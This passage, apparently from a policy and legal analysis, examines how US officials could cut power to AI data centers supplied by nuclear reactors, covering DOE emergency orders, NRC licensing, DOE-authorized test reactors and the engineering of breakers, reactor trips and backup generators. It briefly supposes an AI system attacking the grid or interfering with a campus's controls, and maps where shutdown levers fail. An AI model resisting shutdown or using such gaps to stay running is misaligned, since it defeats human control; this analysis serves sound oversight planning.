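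Similar orders followed through the summer. In its application for the May order, PJM expected demand of about 135,000 MW and reserves of less than 5,800 MW, with 40,400 MW of generation out of service. On July 2, conditions "nearly compelled" PJM to call on the backup generators, according to the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026). During one of that month's heat waves, large customers received a warning that they might have to switch to backup power within 15 minutes, but the instruction never came, according to ReliabilityFirst (2026), a regional body that enforces grid standards. Backup generators did run in Florida during a cold spell in February, the American Public Power Association (2026) reported.

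These orders would probably do better under the D.C. Circuit's test than the Campbell orders did. The May order covered three days, and a grid operator had requested it to address a specific danger. The January order is a little more open to challenge because in it Wright also found an emergency "across the continental United States" for the whole winter.

### Whether section 202(c) could disconnect a data center

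On May 17, 2026, PJM asked DOE to include a new provision in an emergency order. Bryson, who runs PJM's operations, wrote that the order should "expressly allow" utilities to disconnect data centers from the grid, so that the sites would switch automatically to backup power (Bryson (2026), in *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)*). DOE replied the next day with *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), which let PJM direct the generators to run and call on utilities to carry out the order "as needed". Wright quoted or summarized most of PJM's requests but left out the one about disconnection, and the order's instructions do not mention it either.

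DOE may have thought that "as needed" already covered opening a breaker. It may also have doubted its authority, or written the order in a hurry from the January version. The omission is weak evidence about what the law allows, but the May order is not a clear case of DOE authorizing a utility to cut off a data center.

Section 202(c) lets the Secretary require temporary connections between facilities and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity. It does not list disconnecting a customer. The best argument that DOE can order it anyway is that, in a shortage, an order to deliver electricity to homes is also a decision to deliver less to somebody else. The backup orders already come close to requiring disconnection because they cover generators that are not synchronized with the grid. Such a generator normally cannot supply a building until the building has separated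 from the grid, so an order to run it is in effect an order to disconnect the building.

The opposing argument is that everything on the list supplies electricity or moves it to people who need it. Retail service is also mostly a state matter, and the D.C. Circuit was considering the states' role when it called the power a last resort. A court would probably still allow a brief disconnection during a real shortage, especially if the customer had working backup and the alternative was cutting off homes. This is an inference, but it does not go far beyond what DOE has already ordered.

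The argument is much harder to make if the AI system is dangerous but the grid has plenty of power. An official would have to rely on "other causes", and the September ruling leaves little room for that because it ties the emergency to inadequate electricity supply. The reference to war would not help much, because the Secretary could still order only the same list of things. It does remove the need to find a shortage, and the United States only has to be engaged in a war, whereas section 108 requires a declaration by Congress.

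An AI system that was attacking the grid would fall between these cases. Its attacks could cause a shortage, and disconnecting the campus might help to end it. Officials would then have a better tool than section 202(c) in section 215A, which Congress added to the Federal Power Act in 2015. Under that section, the President can identify a grid security emergency, which includes a malicious electronic attack on critical electric equipment. The Secretary may then order whatever "emergency measures" are necessary to protect or restore the reliability of that equipment. The order can bind users of the critical system as well as its owners and operators, and it lasts up to 15 days unless the President renews the finding. Ordering a utility to open its breaker seems to fall within those words, although the campus's owner could argue that cutting the power was unnecessary if disconnecting the campus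 from the internet would be enough.

| Situation | Order the campus onto backup power | Order a utility to disconnect it |
|---|---|---|
| The region is about to run out of power | DOE has authorized this repeatedly | Probably lawful for a short time (inference) |
| An AI system is attacking the grid | Arguable under 202(c), stronger under 215A (inference) | Arguable under 202(c), stronger under 215A (inference) |
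| An AI system is causing harm elsewhere and power is plentiful | Probably unlawful in the D.C. Circuit (inference) | Probably unlawful in the D.C. Circuit (inference) |

A different kind of order would fit the wording of section 202(c) more closely. In a shortage, DOE could direct a plant with a data center campus behind its meter to deliver its whole output to the grid. If Susquehanna had received such an order while it was supplying 300 MW to Amazon, its staff would have had to open the isolation breaker to comply, and the reactor would have kept running. DOE's later orders to PJM were close to this in form. On September 1, 2026, for example, DOE told PJM to dispatch specified generating units as needed, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). No one appears to have used such an order to take power away from a co-located customer, and the plant's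 lines would need spare capacity to carry the extra output. But each step has a basis in the text of section 202(c), as long as the shortage is real.

Even under a valid order of this kind, the campus could still run its own generators. To turn off the computers, an official would have to forbid the campus from making its own electricity, and that power is very hard to find in a section written to get electricity to people who lack it.

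## Reactors for data centers that are off the grid or outside an NRC license

At Susquehanna and Crane, an official who wants to stop operations can try to use an NRC license, a grid connection or a utility's breaker. Some newer projects lack one or more of these. DOE has authorized small test reactors that have no NRC license, and one company plans to follow its test reactor with a larger one to power an AI data center. In Texas, developers are planning campuses that would generate most of their own electricity.

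### DOE's power to authorize a reactor

The Atomic Energy Act requires a license for any "person" who operates a reactor, but its definition of a person excludes DOE. Section 110 of the Act (*Exclusions from license requirement* in the U.S. Code) extends the exemption to facilities that a company builds or runs "under contract with and for the account of" DOE. A private company with such a contract can therefore operate a reactor without an NRC license.

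Congress narrowed this exemption in 1974. Section 202 of the Energy Reorganization Act gives the NRC authority over a DOE demonstration reactor if it is part of a utility's generating system or is run to demonstrate that it is suitable for commercial use (U.S. Code, *Licensing and related regulatory functions respecting selected Administration facilities*). The law firm Orrick concludes in *Beyond the NRC* (2026) that DOE may authorize reactors only for research and its own missions, and that they may generate electricity only as a by-product. DOE can sell that electricity under section 44 of the Atomic Energy Act. It is unsettled whether a company may sell it on DOE's behalf, who keeps the money, and at what point generating electricity becomes the reactor's main purpose.

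In Executive Order 14301, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump interpreted the 1974 law to mean that operating advanced reactors under DOE "and not to produce commercial electric power" would be research rather than a demonstration of commercial suitability. He also told DOE to start a pilot program outside the national laboratories, with the goal of bringing at least three reactors to criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) by July 4, 2026.

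A second order issued the same day, Executive Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025), directed DOE to use all its legal authority to approve privately funded reactors on its own sites, including reactors that power AI. The first was to be running within 30 months, by November 2027.

The two orders are hard to reconcile. If a data center that rents out computing pays for a reactor's electricity, the reactor appears to be producing commercial power. DOE could answer that the reactor's purpose is to learn how it behaves with such a customer, but the President's reading of the 1974 law would not bind a court. An opponent would have a strong case against a reactor that sold power, but a weak one against a reactor that made no electricity.

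Whether a reactor needs an NRC license may also depend on whether it is on private land. Under the NRC's rule, the eCFR's *Exceptions and exemptions from licensing requirements*, a company working directly for DOE needs no license to run a reactor on a site that the government owns or controls. On private land, the rule generally requires the NRC to determine that the law allows an exemption and that the work poses no undue risk. DOE could reply that section 110 contains no such condition. In August 2026, a test reactor built by Oklo in Lockhart, Texas, became the first in the pilot program to reach criticality on private land, according to Patel (2026), in *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*.

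### The Army's separate authority

Section 91 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the President authorize the Defense Department to acquire and run reactors for military purposes, and section 110 exempts those reactors from NRC licensing. Executive Order 14299 told the Army to have a reactor running under its own regulation on a domestic base by September 30, 2028. The Army is considering nine installations, including Fort Bragg and Fort Campbell, according to Orrick's *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026).

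Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about how much of this power the Army could sell. Orrick argues that civilian sales must remain incidental and that the NRC regains authority if commercial service predominates. Ponangi and Haemer (2026), writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank, argue that the test is whether the reactor serves a military purpose, which the military department decides, and that sales to the grid are irrelevant. Both readings would allow a base to sell its surplus, but they would differ if most of a large on-base reactor's output were sold to an AI company and the Army described the computing as a military mission.

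Executive Order 14299 makes that description easier to defend. It told DOE to start designating AI data centers located at DOE facilities, or operated in coordination with them, as critical defense facilities where appropriate. The designation comes from section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which covers grid security emergencies. The Secretary of Energy could use the emergency power in that section to protect a designated data center's electricity supply. The designation would give the owner a good argument against a cutoff, though it would not forbid one.

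A reactor on a military base can still need an NRC license. At Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska, the Air Force wants to buy power from a reactor of about 5 MW that a private developer would own. Because that is a commercial arrangement, the Air Force expects the developer to seek an NRC license.

### Aalo's reactor and Crusoe's data center in Idaho

In August 2025 DOE chose 11 projects from 10 companies for the pilot program. By July 4, 2026, four DOE-authorized reactors had reached criticality. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4*, Antares and Valar Atomics did so in June, followed by Deployable Energy (in another DOE program) and Aalo Atomics.

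In a zero-power test like Aalo's, the chain reaction sustains itself but releases almost no heat, so it cannot drive a turbine. The Department of Energy (2026) described Valar's test the same way. These results therefore do not mean that four new power plants were running. Valar has since agreed with the chip maker Nvidia to explore building AI data centers in Utah, according to KSL's *New partnership touts nuclear-powered AI with minimal water use* (2026).

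Aalo has the most specific plan for a data center. Its test reactor is at Idaho National Laboratory, a DOE site, and has the full-size core of a 10 MW power reactor. The company built it in less than eight months. According to the American Nuclear Society, the reactor that reached criticality was a zero-power version of the planned Aalo-X, though Capacity's *Can nuclear power the AI factory?* (2026) described it as the "Aalo-X reactor" itself. Aalo (2026) said in July that it had begun work on the separate reactor that will generate electricity.

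On July 30, Crusoe (2026), a company that builds AI data centers, announced that it would place one beside Aalo's reactor. Aalo is to power the data center, a Crusoe Spark unit, in 2027. A Spark is prefabricated and slightly larger than a shipping container, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and this one would run Crusoe's cloud service. As of late 2026, the test reactor exists and the power reactor is in progress, but the nuclear-powered data center is still only planned.

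DOE authorizes Aalo's reactor and could order it to stop. The reactor is exempt from NRC licensing only because DOE has sufficient control over it, so Aalo would undermine that exemption if it denied DOE's right to stop the reactor. This makes DOE's position stronger in one respect than the NRC's would be. Depending on its agreement with Aalo, DOE might also be able to end the experiment for reasons unrelated to safety or defense, which the NRC could not do.

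A container of servers on a federal site may be the easiest AI facility in the country for the federal government to turn off. Aalo or Crusoe will presumably own the breaker between the reactor and the computers, since the reactor can power them without a utility. But DOE controls the laboratory and could send someone to make sure the companies open the breaker. The laboratory also has grid power, which is the obvious backup for the Spark unit, and DOE could have the unit's grid supply disconnected too.

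Aalo's commercial product, the Pod, a 50 MW plant with five 10 MW reactors, would not have that advantage. A Pod that sold power to a private data center would need an NRC license, and if it stood on private land, DOE would not control the site.

### When the promoter is also the regulator

DOE would have to halt a reactor that it is publicly promoting. Congress tried to end this conflict between promotion and regulation in 1974, when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave its regulatory work to the NRC. *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025) describes how the conflict affected the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan, which a group of utilities applied to build in 1956. The commission's expert advisers warned that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission withheld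 their report from Congress's atomic energy committee and from Michigan's governor. Its chairman attended the groundbreaking while the application was still under review, and the commission then issued a conditional permit.

Executive Order 14301 recreates part of that arrangement by requiring DOE to give each successful pilot applicant a team to help with its application. The team includes people from the offices that can approve or oppose the project, and every member reports directly to the Secretary of Energy. TechSpot reported that the current Secretary, Chris Wright, sat on Oklo's board before he took office. Oklo has two projects in the pilot. In July 2026 DOE celebrated its program in a fact sheet called *The Golden Era of American Nuclear Energy Has Arrived* (Department of Energy, 2026).

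DOE answers that safety is its top priority and calls its process "fundamentally similar" to the NRC's. NRC staff can also work on DOE's safety reviews, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance. A zero-power test poses little danger because very little radioactive material builds up in the core. The conflict of interest will matter more once these reactors run at full power and an engineer reports a questionable weld or a cracked pipe. The NRC gave Davis-Besse's owner extra time even though the agency had no reactors to promote.

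DOE would have one less reason to hesitate in an AI emergency, because the reactor itself would be working properly and stopping it would not be an admission that DOE had approved a bad design. The Secretary would also have little room to refuse an order from the President. The greater risk is that the President would hesitate too, having made both nuclear power and AI national priorities.

DOE's judgments will also influence the NRC's. Under Executive Order 14300, the NRC must speed up its review of designs that DOE or the Defense Department has tested and focus on risks those agencies have not already addressed. On October 22, 2026, the NRC finished a rule that lets commercial applicants rely on those agencies' test data, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026). The NRC will have full power to stop a commercial Pod,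 but some of its information about the design will come from an agency that wanted the design to succeed.

### Fermi America's campus in Texas

Fermi America, which has no connection to the Michigan reactor, is developing a much larger campus called Project Matador near Amarillo. In 2025 it announced plans for up to 11 gigawatts of power from natural gas, nuclear and other sources. The nuclear power would come from four large reactors, which Fermi expected in the 2030s. It applied to the NRC for a license to cover them. Because this is a commercial project on the ordinary licensing route, the NRC could refuse to let the reactors start or order them to stop later.

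In August 2026 Fermi signed a framework agreement with Hillcore for a power complex of about 2.6 gigawatts, according to Pattanaik's *Hillcore to build 2.6GW power complex at Fermi Matador site in US* (2026). Fermi also secured its first major customer that month, but Bleeker warned in *Fermi Lands Its First Anchor Customer And Names A CEO* (2026) that the company's cash was running down. In October the chip maker AMD agreed to provide credit support for the first data center. The data center's first phase would have 222 MW of computing equipment, according to ServerNews' Russian-language report *AMD поможет Fermi построить колоссальный ИИ-кампус Project Matador в Техасе* (2026).

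Fermi has no reactor for the NRC to stop, and its first computers can run on other power. If the NRC refused the license, the data center could still open, but the refusal would limit how far the campus could grow in the 2030s.

Fermi also arranged in 2025 to buy up to 200 MW from the local utility, Southwestern Public Service. The utility could cut that supply, but a campus with 2.6 GW of its own generation could probably keep running. The Amarillo area is outside the main Texas grid, so the state's 2025 law on disconnecting data centers probably does not apply there. Fermi or its contractors would own the breakers between the campus's power plants and its computers, so an official would need their cooperation to open them, just as an official would have needed Talen's at Susquehanna.

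The NRC does not promote Project Matador the way DOE promotes its pilot reactors. But Fermi has named the campus after President Trump, who can probably now fire NRC commissioners at will, so a commissioner would have reason to worry about being fired for refusing or suspending the project's license.

Crusoe has a similar plan with another developer, Blue Energy, for a data center campus at the Port of Victoria in Texas. Blue Energy would supply the campus with gas power from 2028 and switch to a nuclear plant of up to 1.5 gigawatts by 2031, according to World Nuclear News' *Blue Energy and Crusoe plan Texas nuclear-powered data centre*.

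### Why a small reactor needs backup

A reactor has to stop for maintenance and repairs, and it sometimes trips. If a single reactor ran 95% of the time, which would be very good for a new design, it would still be off for about 18 days a year. Many small reactors are meant to cool themselves without outside electricity, which would make them easier to run off the grid. This cooling protects the core, but the computers would still need another source of power whenever the reactor was off.

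Aalo addresses this by putting several reactors in each plant. Data Centre Magazine's *How Aalo Reached a Nuclear Milestone for Data Centres* describes the Pod as "never fully offline" because its operators would service the five reactors at different times. But the plant can still produce too little power when some reactors are down. The table assumes that each reactor runs 95% of the time and that outages are independent.

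| Data center's demand | Reactors that must be running | Time each year without enough power |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | all five | about 83 days |
| 40 MW | at least four | about 8 days |
| 30 MW | at least three | about 10 hours |

Careful maintenance scheduling would improve these figures. A fault that affected several reactors at once would worsen them, which is a risk because all five have the same design and share turbines. The owner would have to leave two-fifths of the plant's capacity unused in normal operation to come close to continuous supply without outside help. Most owners would find another source of power cheaper. Eielson, whose reactor would produce about 5 MW, already has about 20 MW of diesel generators and a connection to the Alaska grid.

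A campus that calls itself independent because it has a reactor will usually still depend on another company for backup power. If the backup is the grid, a utility can cut it off by opening a breaker. If it is gas or diesel, the campus needs a pipeline or fuel deliveries. An official who wants to shut down the computers can approach the backup supplier, but must cut off the backup as well as the reactor.

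On-site gas plants may be the hardest of these sources for a federal official to stop. No federal agency licenses gas plants to operate the way the NRC licenses reactors, and Senator Cotton's DATA Act would also put fully off-grid plants beyond DOE's emergency powers. An NRC-licensed reactor on the same campus would still need its license.

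## What happens when the reactor stops: one campus under four arrangements

This example uses a plant with two 1,260 MW units, like Susquehanna, and a campus that uses 960 MW around the clock, the size Talen first planned there. The campus could be behind the plant's meter, in front of it, elsewhere on the grid under a purchase contract, or alone with the plant on a system with no grid connection. Stopping a reactor affects the computers differently in each case.

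Suppose the control room receives an order at noon to stop Unit 1 immediately. An operator trips the reactor by hand within seconds, and the generator normally stops supplying power within about a minute. Preparing the order takes much longer, and the NRC needed a week to do so at Peach Bottom.

An order can also allow a gradual shutdown, as the one at Peach Bottom did. If the operators lower Unit 1 from full power to zero over six hours, its output falls by 210 MW an hour. If Unit 1 alone feeds the campus, it can supply the full 960 MW until about 1:26 p.m., after which the campus has to use less power or draw on another source. A protection scheme that responds to a sudden loss of generation might not act during a slow decline, and the grid could begin to supply the shortfall. The plant's staff would then have to open the isolation breaker themselves.

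### Batteries, generators and fuel

A campus that loses its outside power supply switches to its own backup power. *Nuclear Power for Data Centers Playbook* (Epiney, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide from Idaho National Laboratory, gives typical figures for each kind.

| Backup | Time to respond | How long it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterruptible power supply (batteries or flywheels that protect the servers) | Under 1 second | Minutes to hours |
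| Larger battery storage | Under 1 second | 1 to 4 hours |
| Diesel generators | 5 to 10 seconds | Hours to days |
| Natural gas generators | Minutes | Months to years |

The uninterruptible power supply only has to keep the servers running until the diesel generators start. If everything works, the generators are running ten seconds after the campus loses power, and no server has stopped.

Data centers typically install enough backup to cover their normal power use, according to *Advanced Nuclear Technology* (2025), a guide from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the power industry funds. How long that backup lasts depends on the fuel in the tanks and on deliveries. A large diesel generator burns very roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so the whole campus would burn about 67,000 gallons an hour, or 1.6 million gallons a day, which is about 180 tanker trucks. Those deliveries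 would be hard to keep up, so the full campus would probably run on backup for days at most.

The owner could make the fuel last longer by turning off less important servers. At a quarter of the campus's load, a 48-hour supply would last eight days. This matters in an AI emergency because a dangerous system might be able to run on only part of the campus.

Air pollution rules limit backup generators less than fuel does. EPRI warns that running emergency generators outside an emergency could violate a data center's air permit. It is unclear whether a government cutoff would count as an emergency, but a permit violation would not physically shut the generators down.

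Gas generators can run as long as the pipeline supplies them. If the campus has enough of them, an official could not realistically wait for the fuel to run out and would have to get someone to shut off the gas or the generators.

Cooling may fail before the servers lose power. Epiney and colleagues describe how even a brief voltage surge can trip cooling equipment, and then the servers overheat and have to shut down. An official could not count on a cooling failure to stop the servers, since data centers put cooling on backup power too.

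### Behind the meter, with an isolation breaker

In normal operation, Unit 1 sends 960 MW to the campus and 300 MW to the grid, and Unit 2 sends all of its 1,260 MW to the grid. These figures ignore the plant's own use. When Unit 1 trips at noon, the protection scheme should open the isolation breaker almost immediately. The campus switches to batteries and then to diesel generators, so the grid loses only 300 MW.

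Unit 2 can power the whole campus and still send 300 MW to the grid. The plant's staff might need only minutes to switch the campus to Unit 2, but PJM's guidance for Susquehanna required the owner to get permission first. An official who wanted the computers to stay off would therefore have to stop both units or keep anyone from connecting the campus to Unit 2. Stopping both would remove 1,560 MW from the grid.

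If the isolation breaker fails to open, the campus draws its 960 MW from the grid. Equipment at Susquehanna similarly failed to block grid power in November 2023. The net loss to the grid is then 1,260 MW, and the computers keep running without using their generators. PPL could see the flow, but the only breakers it controls also carry the plant's offsite power.

A reactor usually stays off longer than backup diesel generators can run. Epiney and colleagues used data from pressurized-water reactors to estimate that the average outage after an ordinary trip lasts about 137 hours, or nearly six days. A shutdown order can last far longer. Stopping the reactors would therefore eventually leave a campus behind the meter without power if the breaker opened, the backup ran on diesel, and nobody found another supply. Under PJM's new rules, a campus that had reserved firm grid service could keep the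 part of its load covered by that service running throughout the outage.

### In front of the meter

If the campus draws from PPL's lines, both units send their full output to the grid. When Unit 1 trips, the system loses 1,260 MW, and PJM calls on other plants to replace it. The servers keep running on grid power. Unit 2 also keeps running, but it has no special role in supplying the campus.

A reactor trip so close to the campus could still push it onto backup power, because losing a large generator disturbs the voltage nearby. According to Epiney and colleagues, many data centers count such disturbances and switch to their own generators after, for example, three voltage dips within a minute. They then stay off the grid until staff reconnect them by hand. This behavior helped keep more than 1,260 MW of load offline during a disturbance on the eastern grid in 2024, even though the utilities'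 protective equipment had worked correctly. In the example, a campus that left the grid this way would cut the shortfall from 1,260 MW to 300 MW, but its computers would keep running.

Stopping both units would not turn off the servers either, and it would remove 2,520 MW of generation from the grid. At NRC and FERC's *Joint Meeting* (2008), a FERC speaker called the sudden shutdown of large nuclear plants a well-established risk to the power system.

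### A contract delivered through the grid

If the campus is instead 200 miles away, in another utility's territory, and its owner buys 960 MW of the plant's output under contract, the computers are unaffected when the reactor stops at noon. Epiney and colleagues note that under such a contract the plant and the data center can schedule their outages separately.

In principle, Unit 2 could still cover the whole contract. Supply would fall short only if both units stopped, and the companies would then have to settle who pays for replacement power. If both reactors were off for six days and replacement power cost $20 more per megawatt-hour than the contract price, the extra cost would be about $2.8 million.

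### Off the grid

Without a grid, the plant and the campus have to balance supply and demand by themselves from second to second. Two 1,260 MW units are a poor match for a 960 MW campus because more than 60% of their capacity would go unused. Suppose the units share the load equally, at 480 MW each. If Unit 1 trips, Unit 2 has to double its output at once, which it cannot do.

Epiney and colleagues give 5 to 15 minutes as the response time of on-site nuclear power, and a large older unit could well be slower. Until Unit 2 raises its output enough, batteries must supply the missing 480 MW (120 megawatt-hours over 15 minutes) or the campus must turn off half its load. If neither happens quickly enough, the frequency of the small system falls and protective relays trip Unit 2 as well. If the controls work, Unit 2 could be supplying the whole campus by about 12:15, and the order to stop Unit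 1 would have achieved very little.

A developer building off the grid would probably choose smaller reactors. In a model that Epiney and colleagues describe, the cheapest nuclear supply for a 1,000 MW data center off the grid is 21 reactors of 50 MW each, at $103 per megawatt-hour. With grid backup, it is one 1,000 MW reactor, at $87. Neither price includes transmission or battery storage, and the cost estimates are uncertain. Stopping one of the 21 reactors would remove only the spare, so an official trying to cut off the data center's power would need grounds for stopping nearly all of them.

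EPRI considers a direct link with no grid connection less likely than the other arrangements, partly because a reactor can need outside power while shut down. Some advanced designs use molten salt or liquid sodium as coolant, which can solidify if it isn't heated and damage the plant beyond repair. An engineer for Exelon and AEP told FERC that Susquehanna cannot provide black start service, so an off-grid campus with reactors like Susquehanna's would also need large generators to restart them.

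Small reactors that cool themselves avoid part of this problem. The NRC, for example, found that the safety functions in NuScale's design need no outside or on-site electricity in any of the accidents its designers had to plan for.

The table shows how much supply the public grid loses in each arrangement, counting any new demand from the campus as a loss.

| Arrangement | Unit 1 stops | Both units stop | What feeds the computers afterwards |
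|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the meter, breaker opens | 300 MW | 1,560 MW | Backup, unless Unit 2 takes over |
| Behind the meter, breaker fails | 1,260 MW | 2,520 MW | The grid |
| In front of the meter | 1,260 MW | 2,520 MW | The grid |
| Contract delivered through the grid | 1,260 MW | 2,520 MW | The grid |
| Off the grid | 0 | 0 | Unit 2 if only one stops, backup if both do |

### Opening the campus's breaker while the reactors run

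If someone instead opens the breaker to the campus at noon, while both reactors are running, the grid suddenly has a surplus of 960 MW. If the campus is behind the meter, the 960 MW that Unit 1 was sending to the computers flows to the grid, raising the unit's supply to the grid from 300 MW to 1,260 MW. If the campus is in front of the meter, the reactors' output stays the same but 960 MW of demand disappears. Epiney and colleagues treat a change of 50 MW within an hour as significant for grid operators, and this change would be 19 times as large and almost instantaneous. PJM would have to lower other plants' output quickly.

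The effect on the reactor depends on whether the grid can absorb the surplus. A generator's electrical load acts as a brake on its turbine. If the load vanishes, the steam speeds the turbine up, so control valves close in a fraction of a second to protect it. The steam must then go through bypass pipes to the condenser, which turns it back into water. If the bypass cannot take it all, pressure in the reactor rises. In a boiling-water reactor like Susquehanna's, higher pressure collapses some of the steam bubbles in the core, which speeds up the chain reaction. The protection system then shuts the reactor down.

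How much load a unit can lose without tripping varies by design. EPRI cites training material from Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, in which losing more than 50% of the load causes a trip. Under EPRI's own requirements, newer water-cooled reactors should survive a 100% loss. The campus takes 76% of Unit 1's output, so a unit with the 50% limit would trip if the campus stopped drawing power and the grid could not take the excess.

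The grid would normally take most or all of the power the campus had been using, because Unit 1 stays connected. EPRI warns that the grid may not cushion the loss of a campus behind the meter as well as it would the loss of one on the public side, which makes a reactor trip more likely. The warning is reasonable, since the disturbance starts at the plant. But engineers can study this risk for each site, and it is no reason to assume that opening the isolation breaker would stop the reactor.

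An off-grid plant has nowhere to send the surplus power. Both units lose all their load except the plant's own equipment, and reactors with the 50% limit would trip together. The plant would then depend on its emergency power supply for cooling.

Designers of nuclear plants plan for trips, but they assume only a certain number of sudden load losses over a plant's life. One emergency cutoff should fit within that number, but regular full-scale tests of the cutoff might exceed it.

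A gentler method is for the campus to reduce its load before anyone opens the breaker. At 50 MW a minute this would take about 19 minutes, and PJM could lower other plants' output at the same pace. But this requires the campus's cooperation. If the owner refused, or an AI system was interfering with the campus's controls, an official might have to open the breaker without waiting for the load to fall.

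### What the NRC and the industry say about safety

The NRC does not appear to have published a formal position on the safety of co-located loads. Section 50.59 of its rules allows plant owners to make many changes without prior approval if the changes pass certain tests. *Considerations for Behind-the-Meter Large Electrical Loads* (Klein, 2025), an EPRI presentation, lists a 50.59 assessment as part of the institute's research on connecting a campus to an existing plant. If an owner concludes that the connection passes the tests, the NRC does not have to approve it in advance, although inspectors can examine the owner's reasoning later.

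Klein also lists sudden load loss, offsite power, protective relays, and the difference between plants with one generator and plants with several. These subjects matter because a campus that trips one reactor at a two-unit site could also disturb the other. EPRI's guide says any arrangement other than an ordinary grid connection needs careful attention to nuclear licensing and safety.

Government researchers are less certain than the industry about the benefits of co-location. *Navigating Integration* (Talbot, Bryan and colleagues, 2025), another report from Idaho National Laboratory, suggests that co-location could improve safety but also lists its effect on safety as an open question. This uncertainty is reasonable because co-location at this scale has hardly any operating record.

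In a July 2024 paper published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, former Exelon and PJM executive Michael Kormos argued that co-location spares the data center long delays and gives the plant a steady customer, Utility Dive reported. The claim about a steady customer is weaker for AI than for ordinary computing. According to Epiney and colleagues, demand at AI training centers swings widely and quickly as jobs start and finish, while nuclear plants change output slowly. The grid has to absorb those swings if the data center is behind the meter, and batteries would have to if it is off the grid.

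NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, described its work on large loads to FERC in the PJM co-location case. It had set up a task force, published a report on an incident in which a group of large loads suddenly stopped drawing power from the grid, and begun an action plan for its board. NERC focuses on the grid, but a disturbance that starts at a data center can reach a reactor through the same lines.

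Mahdi raises a different danger in an opinion piece for RTO Insider: ransomware in a data center might force the nuclear plant beside it to trip. He compares this to the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which shut down its pipeline to keep the infection from spreading. The comparison is imperfect, because a plant and a campus can share a power cable without sharing a computer network. But an attacker who controlled the campus could still switch its load on and off, which would affect the plant through the cable. This gives an official worried about an AI system a reason to open the isolation breaker early, while the reactor is still running normally.

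### Cutting the plant's own grid connection

Ordering PPL to disconnect the whole plant is the most dangerous way to cut power to the campus, and it might not work. An official might consider it if Talen refused to open the isolation breaker.

Both reactors would lose their offsite power at once. Unit 2 would also lose its entire load and probably trip. It would then have only emergency diesels and batteries to run the equipment that removes its decay heat. The official would be deliberately causing a loss of offsite power, which Epiney and colleagues estimate happens to a pressurized-water reactor about once every 42 years and lasts 18 hours on average.

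Regulators have long treated a loss of offsite power as serious. A speaker at an NRC meeting in 1997 said that accidents beginning with one are important contributors to risk at many nuclear plants. At the 2008 joint meeting with the NRC, the FERC speaker called it a major concern for the plants' safe operation. An accident would still require the emergency generators and other backups to fail, and they usually work. But the official would be relying on them at two reactors at once, whereas opening the isolation breaker would not have put either reactor's supply at risk.

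The computers, meanwhile, might stay on. Unit 1 would lose only the 300 MW it was sending to the grid, or 24% of its load, because the campus would still be drawing 960 MW. EPRI notes that a large load behind the meter could help a plant avoid tripping when it loses the grid, depending on the design. But PJM maintains that a nuclear unit cannot run as an island, so Unit 1, then supplying only the campus, would probably trip before long. When it did, the isolation breaker would have no grid power to block.

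The public would lose 1,560 MW instantly. Large disturbances can spread. Participants at the NRC meeting heard that two disturbances on the western grid within five weeks in 1996 tripped 190 power plants, including several nuclear units. If the campus is in front of the meter or buys power by contract, disconnecting the plant would not affect the campus's supply.

### What each cutoff would take

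The table gives the least harmful way to end the outside power supply in each arrangement. It also includes the reactor shutdown that an official might try if the owner of a plant with a behind-the-meter campus refused to open its breaker. In every row, backup generators could keep the computers running for hours to days on diesel, or much longer on gas, so someone would also have to turn off the generators or the servers. The delays are estimates for PJM's region. *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework for Large Loads and Co-Located Generation* (Gulstone, Forshay and colleagues, 2026) reports that FERC has not adopted a single nationwide tariff for large loads, so the terms may differ elsewhere.

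| Arrangement | Act needed | Who must carry it out | Legal basis | Likely delay | What else loses power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the meter | Open the isolation breaker and keep Unit 2 from taking over | The plant's staff | In a shortage, a section 202(c) order to send the plant's full output to the grid (inference); otherwise none that is clear | Minutes if the owner agrees; hours to days for an order, longer if a court blocks it | Nothing; the grid gains 960 MW |
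| Behind the meter, owner refuses to open the breaker | Stop both reactors | The plant's staff, under an NRC order | A danger at the reactors, or section 108 after Congress declares an emergency | Days to prepare the order, then seconds for a trip or hours for a gradual shutdown | The grid loses 1,560 MW |
| In front of the meter | Open every breaker that feeds the campus | The transmission owner, with PJM | A brief section 202(c) order in a shortage, or section 215A if the AI system is attacking the grid (inference); otherwise none that is clear | Minutes once the utility accepts an order; hours to days to issue one | Normally nothing |
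| Contract delivered through the grid | Open every breaker at each site the contract supplies | The local utility at each site | The same as in front of the meter | The same, plus time to identify the sites and their utilities | Normally nothing |
| Off the grid | Open the breaker between the plant and the campus | The plant's or the campus's staff | None that is clear for the breaker; an NRC order can stop unsafe reactors | Minutes if the owner agrees; possibly weeks if not | Both reactors may trip and lose their main source of power for cooling |
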